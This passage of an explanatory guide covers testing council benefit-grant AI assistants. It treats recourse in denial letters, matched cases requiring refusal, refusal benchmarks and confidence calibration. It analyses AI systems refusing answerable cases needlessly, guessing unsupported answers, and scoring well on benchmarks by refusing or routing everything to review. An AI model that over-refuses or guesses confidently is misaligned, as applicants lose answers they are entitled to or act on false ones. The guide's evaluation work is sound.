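| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 cases, which are hard because the person in each has to change an average of 4.5 facts. On these cases, more reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76% to 78%.

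Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The commercial models gained at most five points because they had little room to improve. Surprisingly, asking three smaller models to state exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. Giving the same three models a computed list of every reason worked best, raising their average to 95%. A council that has already coded its rules could supply this list in the live system as well as in the test.

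Arunkumar also had three models rate a sample of the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were true, the models approved nearly everything, and their ratings barely predicted recourse (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. A tester using a model to grade recourse should first compare its ratings with computed verdicts.

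### Following the advice as written

An explanation can pass the recourse test and still give bad advice. Suppose a letter tells Ada to bring her income down to £19,000 and her savings down to £6,000. The letter passes because it cites both facts. But R2 requires savings *below* £6,000, so the council would turn her down a third time.

To test whether following an explanation's advice would change the decision, Arunkumar had a model list the specific changes each explanation proposed, then ran the rules with exactly those changes. When three smaller models had to say what would need to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations passed the recourse test, but following the advice worked for only 17% to 21%. In another trial, 13 models addressed the applicant directly, at any length. Between 37% and 95% of each model's explanations passed, and the advice worked for 8% to 56%.

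Part of that gap probably comes from letters that name the right facts without proposing a definite change. Nobody checked by hand how well the model listed the proposed changes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a benchmark should report both rates, because an applicant can act only on the advice in the letter.

### Adding the test to a benchmark

For the heating grant, the program that computes reference answers can also compute recourse validity:

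```python
from itertools import product

VALUES = {"income": [19999, 20000],
          "savings": [4999, 5999, 6000],
          "months": [11, 12],
          "applied": [date(2026, 3, 31), date(2026, 4, 1)]}

def recourse_valid(facts, cited, fixed):
    free = [f for f in cited if f not in fixed]
    for new in product(*(VALUES[f] for f in free)):
        if decide(**{**facts, **dict(zip(free, new))}) == "qualifies":
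            return True
    return False
```

`VALUES` holds one figure from each range that the rules treat differently, so the search covers every case that matters. If it finds no change that would alter the decision, none exists. With a larger set of rules, the tester may be able to try only a sample of combinations, and a failed search then doesn't prove that no such change exists. For this reason, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, recommend three verdicts: yes, no, and an abstention when the search was incomplete.

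The tester then marks the facts that must stay fixed, which always include the request. A second, stricter score also fixes whatever the applicant can't change, and choosing those facts takes judgment. For SNAP, Arunkumar fixed citizenship and whether anyone in the household is elderly or disabled. For public housing, a three-year bar after a drug-related eviction stayed changeable because the bar lapses. Residence under R3 is similar, since an applicant can only wait. The code also counts only an outright approval, so a council that regards a possible R4 waiver as real recourse would have to count that result too.

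Next, a person or model lists the facts that each explanation cites as reasons. "You have lived here for 14 months, which meets R3" mentions a fact but doesn't give it as a reason. In a check of 200 explanations, the lists made by Arunkumar's extraction model and by a human led to the same verdict 95% of the time. When the verdicts differed, the model's list was nearly always more generous, so a tester should check a sample of the model's lists by hand.

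The cases also have to include people with several reasons for denial. The 18 heating grant cases vary one rule at a time, so everyone in them who doesn't qualify fails exactly one rule. The tester should add applicants who fail two or three rules and report the results for them separately.

### When nothing the applicant can change would help

Suppose the council restricted the grant to people born before 1960, and Dan, born in 1975, applied with an income of £21,000. No letter could give him recourse, because he can't change his birth year. Such cases may be common. When Arunkumar held constant the facts that people can't change, 45% of the SNAP denials with several reasons could not be reversed by any other change, nor could 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for public housing. The stricter score leaves these cases out, and the study didn't measure whether models tell people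 that no change they could make would reverse the decision.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation in such cases and alert the model's developers or a regulator. Alerting someone is sensible, but a public body usually has to give reasons, and reasons also help people spot mistakes. If the council has the wrong date of birth for Dan, he can only find out if the letter states the date it used.

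A good letter to Dan would give the rule and his recorded date of birth, tell him that no change he can make would qualify him, and explain how to correct the record or appeal. It could mention his income, but it shouldn't suggest that earning less would help. If the obstacle is temporary, as with an applicant four months short of meeting the residence rule, the letter should give the date it ends.

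The tester can use the program to confirm that no change would alter the decision, then have a grader check that the letter tells the applicant so. The tester also needs to check for the opposite error, where a letter says nothing would help when something would. Telling Ada that nothing would help would probably harm her more than giving only one of the reasons for the decision, because she might never apply again.

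### Weaknesses of the measure

A system can pass every case that has any recourse by citing every fact on file. A letter that attributes Ada's denial to her income, savings, residence and application date would pass, although two of those facts did not contribute to it. The benchmark should therefore also report precision, meaning here the share of cited facts that belong to some reason, which is 2/4 for this letter. This is similar to citation precision but counts facts instead of rules.

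Precision can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the recourse test in 99% of the denials with several reasons, citing 4.9 facts on average with a precision of 0.81. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in 96%, citing 3.9 facts with a precision of 0.93. A council that wants short letters might reasonably prefer Haiku. The same number of facts picked at random would have passed only 45% of the time for Opus and 33% for Haiku, so neither model passed just by citing many facts.

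The study's rates also do not describe real applicants. Arunkumar listed every possible combination of facts and drew cases from that list with equal probability. For public housing, 2,292 of the 2,304 combinations lead to a denial, and 2,204 of those denials have more than one reason. Real applicants probably have fewer reasons for denial, because many people apply only if they expect to qualify. A council could find out how many of last year's denials had several reasons by running its coded rules on them.

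*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* is a preprint by a single author, who also did all the human labelling. Its programs simplify the law, and the SNAP version covers only people living alone. Its readers were also language models. When they saw only one of several reasons for a denial, they picked a set of facts that could reverse the denial in just 1% to 4% of trials. When they saw every reason, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. To learn how people respond, the council could show both versions of Ada's letter to a few dozen applicants and ask what they would do next.

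## Writing cases in which the system should not answer

The rules and Ada's file contain enough information to decide her case, so a test with only applicants like her can't show whether a system refuses when it should. The tester also needs cases in which a direct answer would be wrong, and the reference answer for each must specify the right kind of refusal.

### Seven reasons not to answer

Eve, another invented applicant, applied in May 2026 with an income of £18,000, savings of £4,000 and 14 months' residence. Her form mentions that she moved to the area after a family emergency. The council has not decided yet. She asks whether she qualifies, and the correct answer is yes. Each row below shows one change to her case that means the system should no longer answer directly.

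| Reason not to answer | Edit to Eve's case | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Delete her savings | Ask for the figure |
| Missing rule | Add £4,000 a year in disability payments, with no rule on whether they count as income | Tell her that the rules leave this open and refer her to the council |
| Conflicting rules | Add a second current page, of equal authority, that sets the savings limit at £3,000 | Give both limits and refer her to the council |
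| Discretion | Change her residence to eight months | Tell her that she does not meet R3 and refer her to an officer for a possible waiver under R4 |
| Outdated rule | Remove the £6,000 limit, leaving only the £5,000 limit that expired on 31 March 2026 | Tell her that the limit has expired and where to find the current one |
| False premise | Change her question to "Why did the council turn me down?" | Tell her that the council has not decided yet |
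| Outside scope | Change her question to ask about a council tax discount | Tell her that the service covers only the heating grant and name the right office |

Eve's original case and any one of these versions form a matched pair, meaning two cases that differ by one edit, where the system should answer one and refuse the other. The system passes the pair only if it gets both right. A system that always answers or always refuses therefore passes no pairs.

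The tester has to work out the reference answer again after each edit, because some edits leave the case settled. If the tester deletes Ada's savings instead of Eve's, Ada still does not qualify, because her income rules her out. The program that computes reference answers can check this by trying every value the missing fact could take. The case is open only if the outcomes differ. Ada's edited form is worth keeping as a settled case, because if every form with a blank box called for a refusal, a system could pass by looking for blanks.

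### Removing the source of the answer

Writing these edits by hand takes time. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, present software called KnowOrNot that automates one of them, the removal of a needed fact from the source material. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the source text into single facts.
2. For each fact, a model writes one question that the fact answers, along with the answer.
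3. Filters drop questions that are too similar to others in their keywords or meaning.
4. The software takes one question and its answer out of the collection. It then puts that question to the system, with some or all of the remaining pairs as source material.
5. Another model judges whether the system refused.

For the heating grant, one pair would be the £6,000 savings limit and a question asking what the limit is. With that pair removed, the system should reply that the material does not give the limit. Refusing is always right in the refusal test, so nobody has to write or check a reference answer.

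Foo and colleagues used the method to build PolicyBench, which has 331 questions about government policy in Singapore: 135 on immigration, 112 on pensions, 55 on driving rules and 29 on health insurance. They tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with three prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked it to cite a fact, or to write "no citation" if none was relevant. In the conservative prompt, they told it to rely strictly on the material and otherwise reply "I don't know". In the opinion prompt, they presented the material as somebody's beliefs and asked what that person would say.

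They also varied how much material the model received. These are the shares of questions it refused:

| Material supplied | Basic | Conservative | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | not tested | not tested |
| All remaining pairs | 26.6% | 49.2% | 32.0% |
| The five pairs closest to the question | 40.2% | 60.7% | 38.4% |
| The five pairs closest to hypothetical answers that a model wrote first (HyDE) | 39.0% | 60.1% | 39.3% |

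Even the best combination gave unsupported answers to almost 40% of the questions. Replacing the basic prompt with the conservative one raised the refusal rate by 20 to 23 percentage points.

Refusals also varied by topic. With the conservative prompt and the five closest pairs, GPT-4o refused 84% of the driving questions but only 51% of the pension questions. Foo and colleagues attribute such differences to how complex and how specialised each topic is. But they had only one topic for each combination of complexity and specialisation, so any other difference between the topics could explain the result equally well.

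A bigger weakness is that PolicyBench contains only the unanswerable half of each matched pair, so a system that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect refusal rate. The results can't show whether the conservative prompt made GPT-4o better at noticing gaps or just more reluctant to answer. The tester can easily fix this by putting the removed material back and asking the question again.

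*Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has newer scores for the same 331 pairs. GovTech last ran it in August 2026, using a conservative prompt. Its leaderboard scores range from 24% to 70% and average 58%. A grading model first checks for refusals and then grades the accuracy of the remaining answers, so the scores may not be pure refusal rates. If they are close to refusal rates, newer models as a group have improved little on GPT-4o.

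### When other facts reveal the answer

KnowOrNot assumes that removing one pair removes the answer. Its filters make this more likely by dropping questions that closely resemble each other. But the remaining facts could still give the answer together even if no single one does, a possibility that Foo and colleagues wrongly rule out.

Suppose the tester removes the statement that the limit is £6,000 but leaves two other facts, that the limit was £5,000 until 31 March 2026 and that it rose by £1,000 the next day. Together, these still give the current limit, so a system that answers £6,000 is correct, but the test would count its answer as a failure to decline. Filters that compare questions for similarity could easily miss this problem.

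GPT-4o's results suggest that such leaks were not widespread in PolicyBench. Given no material, it answered 325 questions and got 78 (24%) at least partly right. With the basic prompt and all the remaining pairs, it answered 243 and got 64 (26%) right. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. If the remaining pairs had often revealed the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy should have risen more.

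Immigration may be an exception, since GPT-4o got 21 of 134 answers right with no material and 25 of 104 with all the remaining pairs. Immigration rules often refer to one another, so a few leaks would not be surprising, but the difference is small and could also be due to chance.

A tester can check for leaks by giving a person the remaining material and asking whether they can work out the answer. The best questions to check first are those the system answered correctly.

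### Correct answers from memory

One of KnowOrNot's sample questions asks which Apollo mission lasted longest. The supplied facts don't include the answer, so the model should refuse. It replies that it was Apollo 17, and the test counts this as a failure even though the answer is correct.

The user can't check this answer against the supplied material, as with the ungrounded claim about aspirin, even though it is true and more useful than "I don't know". On Singapore's policies, most answers from memory were also wrong. GPT-4o's answers were at least partly right 24% of the time with no material, and 33% of the time with its most accurate combination of prompt and material. A service that allowed these answers would give out two or three wrong ones for every right one. Rules also change, so an answer that was right when the model learned it may be wrong by the time someone relies on it.

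The argument for forbidding a model to answer from memory depends on how often its memory is wrong. If it were right 99% of the time, forbidding such answers might hurt applicants more than it helped them, at least on questions where a mistake does little harm. An answer from memory can pass the test only if the specification allows outside sources. Either way, the tester should report correct and incorrect unsupported answers separately, because a council would respond very differently to a system if its unsupported answers were usually true.

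### Controlled edits

Removing a fact tests only one reason to refuse. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, test six, each with its own refusal code:

- The question is ambiguous.
- The sources contradict each other.
- Information is missing.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The sources have the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.
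- The question asks for an opinion or prediction that facts can't supply.

The researchers began with 100 questions that the leading models in their study could answer from a supplied passage. Four language models then edited the questions and passages, using a list of 176 possible changes. Each edit was low, medium or high strength. A low-strength edit adds a slight difficulty that a competent reader can resolve, so the system should still answer. The system should refuse after a medium- or high-strength edit. The researchers kept an edit only if all four models approved it.

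This produced 1,600 cases with a short passage, of which the system should answer 536. The researchers used a separate set of 100 questions to build another 1,506 cases, in which the system has to read several documents. An expert checked 180 cases of each kind and approved 93.1% of those with a short passage and 88.3% of those with several documents.

An example from the 2026 conference version by Muhamed and colleagues shows how hard it is to write a clean pair. The original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The reference answer is 1611, but the passage gives that as the year the company gained a foothold there. The edit makes the question ambiguous by shortening the name in it to "the company" and adding a sentence about the Dutch East India Company.

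But gaining a foothold isn't taking control, so the original passage arguably doesn't answer the question either. A careful model might refuse to answer both versions, and the test would count one of those refusals as needless. Selecting questions for which every leading model gives the expected answer doesn't prevent this, because models that read the passage carelessly will give that answer. A person should check the original cases as carefully as the edited ones.

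### Needless refusals, unsupported answers and wrong reasons

On the short passages, GPT-4o gave unsupported answers in only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found that this trade-off was common, with a correlation of −0.78 between models' rates of unsupported answers and needless refusals.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the short passages, refusing with the right code in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Unsupported answers also became much more common, which is a concern for a council whose rules are spread over many web pages.

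The models also confused one reason with another. They used the "missing information" code in 25% of their responses to the short-passage cases, although it was correct for only 184 of the 1,600 cases (11.5%). Some of these errors are defensible. For example, a passage that gives two salaries does lack the information needed to work out a city's average income. Requiring an exact match therefore probably understates how well the models did.

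When the system declines to answer, the next step matters more to an applicant than the refusal code. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed the refusal categories in *EARS* around that step. They worked on an assistant at the e-commerce company Shopify, in which a coordinating model passes merchants' requests to specialised models. Annotators first decided whether each request was ambiguous. If it was clear, they decided whether the specialised model could fulfil it, and if not, whether the model lacked information, lacked the ability, or had received a request meant for another model. Depending on the category, the coordinator can ask for clarification, get the missing information or send the request elsewhere.

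A council can grade refusals in the same way. If Eve leaves out her savings, the system should pass as long as it asks for them, whether it calls the problem a missing fact or an unclear application. If it sends her to an officer instead, it has refused correctly but given her the wrong next step, and the grader should record that as a separate kind of error.

Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that programmed edits may miss the messiness of real documents, and Xie and colleagues raise a similar concern about edited questions. Real applicants rarely leave out exactly one fact. They may enter their savings in the wrong box, or write "about five or six thousand". The tester should therefore add cases from the council's enquiry log, even though these won't come in neat pairs.

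### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models notice less often than ordinary ones that a question has no definite answer. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, which have unknown or subjective answers, false premises, outdated information, missing context or unclear intent. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

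The researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each one refused when it should. Depending on the question set, the models did so anywhere from nearly always, on one set of unanswerable questions, to almost never, on a set of medical ones. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek R1 and a model called s1.1, refused an average of 24% less often than the ordinary models they were built on.

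The drop also appeared in mathematics, where reasoning training usually helps. The researchers made some of the mathematics cases by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. This edit is much cruder than removing Eve's savings, yet the reasoning models often made up the missing details and solved the problem. They expressed doubt more often in their working than in their final answers. When the researchers allowed s1.1 more reasoning on mathematics and science questions, its accuracy rose but its refusals did not improve, and on some datasets they fell. Instructions that described when not to answer increased refusals in both ordinary and reasoning models.

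These figures have some measurement error. The model used to identify refusals matched human judgments 88% of the time, and its definition of a refusal included partial answers and answers with caveats.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models can often recognise the flaw in an unanswerable mathematics problem but still fail to refuse. They interrupted five models partway through such problems and asked for an answer. In more than half of the attempts that would otherwise have repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, the model could correctly refuse at one of the interruptions.

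The five models refused at very different rates when they weren't interrupted. All had been instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) did so for 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, for 47.2%. In *RefusalBench*, extra reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point, so reasoning doesn't always reduce refusals by anything close to 24%.

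*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its main finding may not hold for models a council would buy now. GovTech's scores from August 2026 suggest that unsupported answers are still common, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. If a supplier lets the council choose how much a model reasons, the council can run its matched pairs at each setting and compare the results.

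### When an "unknown" option causes refusals

Offering "unknown" as a choice can itself cause refusals. A tester might offer it to make grading easier, for example by asking whether Eve qualifies and allowing the answers yes, no or unknown. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, which they later updated with 2026 models. They used true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer, and tested three small commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

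When the researchers added "Unknown" as a choice, the models picked it for 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the harder of the two question sets, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. The models picked a meaningless word almost as often. One model chose "Cerulean" and called it "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

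Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had picked it. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the researchers overstate the result when they take it as evidence that the models could have answered all along. If a model can answer a share *k* of these questions without guessing and guesses the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* is 0.32. On that assumption, the models could answer only about a third of the questions without guessing, and it was reasonable for them to pick the option on the others.

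Some of the refusals were still needless, and a benefits test could produce the same effect, since "Does Eve qualify?" also has two possible answers. The simplest solution is to let the system reply in its own words, as it would to the public. A tester who needs fixed choices should run the settled cases with and without "unknown" and report the difference. The effect was weaker in Google's larger Gemma models, so it may matter less for a system that uses a large model.

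### When every right answer is "needs review"

Conflicting rules are a good reason to involve a person, so a tester might reasonably write a set of conflicts and give them all the reference answer "needs review". The benchmark in *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) has 600 tasks in four equal groups, and all 150 tasks in the conflict group have this reference answer.

The researchers tested a small language model with and without a controller, a program that can override the model's decision using fixed rules. These are the shares of correct decisions:

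| Tasks | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Compliance checks | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Conflicting policies | 40.7% | 100.0% |
| All 600 | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| All except conflicts | 58.2% | 48.2% |

The controller improves the overall score, but it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points when the conflict tasks are excluded. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report this and recommend using such controllers only where the rules are explicit.

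The benchmark rewards sending every task to a person. "Needs review" is the right decision in 272 of the 600 tasks, so a system that always chose it would score 45.3%, compared with 38.0% for a standard retrieval system in the same study. The benchmark separately records whether a person should look at each task, which is true for 453 of them. Sending all 600 to a person would give an F1 score of 0.86 on that measure, level with the best method in the study.

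To avoid this, the tester should include conflicts that the rules resolve. For example, an applicant with savings of £5,500 applies in May 2026. An old guidance page gives the savings limit as £5,000 until 31 March 2026, and R2 gives it as £6,000 from 1 April. Only R2's limit applies in May, so the system should answer that the applicant qualifies if they meet the other rules. If the tester changes the dates on the old page so that it is also current, and gives it the same authority as R2, the system should refer the applicant to the council. A system that refers applicants whenever pages disagree will get only the edited version right.

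## Scoring refusals and stated confidence

Once a test contains both answerable cases, which the rules and facts settle, and unanswerable ones, it needs a score that covers both. The tester starts by sorting each response into one of five outcomes:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable case | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Needless refusal |
| Unanswerable case | Unsupported answer | Unsupported answer | Correct refusal |

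An unanswerable case has no correct direct answer, so even a lucky guess counts as unsupported.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose the council decides that a needless refusal costs 1 and that an error (a wrong or unsupported answer) costs 10. The units don't matter, only the ratio. If the system has a chance *p* of being right, then:

- average cost of answering = (1 − *p*) × cost of an error
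- cost of refusing = cost of a refusal

Answering has a lower expected penalty than refusing when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than 1 − (penalty for a refusal / penalty for an error). Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one. If a refusal has a penalty of 1 and an error has a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.9. At *p* = 0.85, the expected penalty is 1.5 for answering and 1 for refusing, so the system should refuse.

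The formula penalizes every refusal, while the council penalizes only needless ones. This difference hardly changes the threshold. If *q* is the chance that the case is answerable, the average penalty for refusing is *q*, so the threshold becomes 1 − *q*/10. But *p* can't be higher than *q*, because a direct answer to an unanswerable case is always wrong. Answering is therefore better than refusing only if *q* is above 10/11, which puts the threshold between 0.9 and 0.909.

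### Three systems and two mixes of cases

Three invented systems take a test with 120 answerable and 80 unanswerable cases:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 110 | 84 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 32 | 120 |
| Unsupported answers | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct refusals | 20 | 74 | 80 |
| Average cost | 3.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

System B, for example, gets 10 penalty points for each of its 10 errors and 1 for each of its 32 needless refusals, for a total of 132, or 0.66 per case. System C has the lowest penalty, although it refuses every case and is no more useful than having no system.

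C scores best partly because the tester made 40% of the cases unanswerable, to have enough of them to measure. Suppose that only 5% of the council's real enquiries are unanswerable. B's average penalty is 0.60 per answerable case (72/120) and 0.75 per unanswerable case (60/80), so its average in real use would be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.61. The same calculation gives 1.17 for A and 0.95 for C, which makes B clearly the best.

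B beats C when more than about 65% of cases are answerable. The council therefore needs to estimate what share of its real enquiries are answerable, which it can do by having caseworkers label a random sample.

### What the usual scores hide

Published benchmarks rarely report costs. These are some of the scores they use instead, for the same three systems on the original 200 cases:

| Score | System A | System B | System C |
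|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable cases | 91.7% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Refusal recall: share of unanswerable cases refused | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Refusal precision: share of refusals that were correct | 100% | 69.8% | 40.0% |
| F1 of precision and recall | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Mean of accuracy and recall | 58.3% | 81.3% | 50.0% |

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. That is reasonable for those models, but ranking by recall would put C first on these 200 cases.

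*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both precision and recall on the same benchmark. Telling a 14-billion-parameter base model to abstain when appropriate raised its recall from 38.7% to 59.5% but lowered its precision from 90.6% to 85.6%. Reporting only one of these measures could make the change look like a pure gain or a pure loss.

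Precision also depends heavily on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 47% of their questions were unanswerable. If only 5% had been, and the model had still refused the same share of each kind, about 37% of its refusals without the instruction would have been correct, instead of 90.6%.

The last row of the table resembles the Calibrated Refusal Score, the main score in Muhamed and colleagues' *RefusalBench*. Despite its name, the score doesn't use the model's confidence. It averages accuracy on the answerable cases with the share of unanswerable cases that the model refuses for the right reason. This keeps C from ranking first, but a wrong answer to an answerable question lowers the score no more than a needless refusal does.

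### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

A tester who compared only accuracy would choose System A, which makes seven times as many errors as B. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that scoring only accuracy helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than a refusal.

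"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric may put an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains made-up claims. Developers who want high scores on these benchmarks have a reason to train their models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9. (At *t* = 0.75 they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) For answerable cases, the scoring at *t* = 0.9 is the council's scale with one point added throughout, so penalties of 0, 1 and 10 become scores of 1, 0 and −9.

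They want the threshold in the instructions so that developers know what the test rewards. The threshold also lets the tester check a system that states no confidence. The tester runs the same questions with *t* at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and checks whether the system refuses more and makes fewer errors as *t* rises.

Their argument that scoring rewards guessing seems mathematically sound to me, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. They support it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but don't compare models trained under different scoring rules. They also trace some falsehoods to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text, before anyone optimises it for benchmarks.

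*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and extends it to other parts of training. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer fluent, confident answers. According to the paper, using a language model as the grader makes this bias worse. If so, changing how benchmarks score refusals would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

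A buyer can add a rule for refusals later only if something, such as the model's stated confidence, separates its good answers from its bad ones. An accuracy score doesn't show whether anything does. This weakens a possible defence of accuracy-only tests, that they measure what a model knows and the buyer can deal with refusals afterward.

Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") does not account for how serious an error is. They consider penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the application and its users. That is true of a general benchmark, but a council testing one system for one grant knows both, so it can set penalties that reflect the harm.

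### Choosing a threshold from stated confidence

Suppose System A also states its confidence in each answer. The council could then turn its less confident answers into refusals. These are invented results for the original 200 cases:

| Lowest confidence allowed | Direct answers | Errors | Coverage | Risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 70 | 90% | 39% | 3.50 |
| 70% | 140 | 36 | 70% | 26% | 1.85 |
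| 90% | 100 | 12 | 50% | 12% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 60 | 3 | 30% | 5% | 0.46 |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers directly, and risk is the share of those answers that are errors. Plotting risk against coverage at every confidence threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. If confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls. Otherwise, the curve is roughly flat, and refusing the least confident cases only makes the system less useful.

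With a threshold of 95%, A has a lower total penalty than B or C on this test. Chow's rule gave a threshold of 90%, but it assumes that stated confidence matches the real chance of being right. Of the 40 answers that A gave with a confidence of at least 90% but below 95%, only 31 (78%) were right. The council can correct for this by choosing the threshold using its practice cases and checking it on the private ones.

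### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Two common measures compare stated confidence with results. In both, confidence runs from 0 to 1:

- Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- expected calibration error (ECE) = the sum, over all bins, of (share of answers in the bin) × (gap between average confidence and share right)

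A bin is a range of confidence, such as 90% to 100%. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 95% confidence and 35 of them (70%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. If the system gave 200 answers in all, this bin adds 50/200 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the expected calibration error (ECE).

The Brier score for these 50 answers is (35 × 0.05² + 15 × 0.95²) / 50 = 0.27. If the system had stated 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21. Because it is overconfident, the system gives all 50 answers at a threshold of 90%, and its 15 errors bring a total penalty of 150. Refusing all 50 would have brought a penalty of at most 50.

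A model can have a low ECE and still be badly calibrated on individual topics. Suppose it gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, 25 about opening hours and 25 about denials. If all the answers about opening hours are right and 15 of those about denials are, then 80% of the answers in the bin are right and the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though only 60% of the answers about denials are right. The tester should therefore check calibration separately for each topic. The ECE also depends on where the tester sets the boundaries between bins.

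Another weakness of ECE is that it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a system is overconfident.

The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A system that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets a better (lower) score of 0.1875.

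*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was certainly badly calibrated, because it scored 0.367 and a perfectly calibrated system can't be expected to score above 0.25. Scoring worse than the guesser doesn't by itself show that the other four were badly calibrated too.

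The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103 to three decimal places. The benchmark's finding that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated therefore depends on a negligible difference at the top. The finding is more convincing further down the ranking.

### Poor calibration with useful ranking

A system can state badly wrong probabilities and still put its answers in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating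 50% every time.

Its forecasts were still informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. AUROC, here the chance that a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one, was 0.714. That figure is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems, and forecasting whether one can prove a theorem is very different from answering a question about savings. But with any system, moving the threshold will help the council much only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

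### How well current models state their confidence

*RefusalBench* provides the most relevant evidence because it tested whether models answered or refused based on supplied text. Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models to state one of five confidence levels, from "very uncertain" (below 30%) to "very confident" (90–100%). Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.406 to 0.580 for answers and from 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals.

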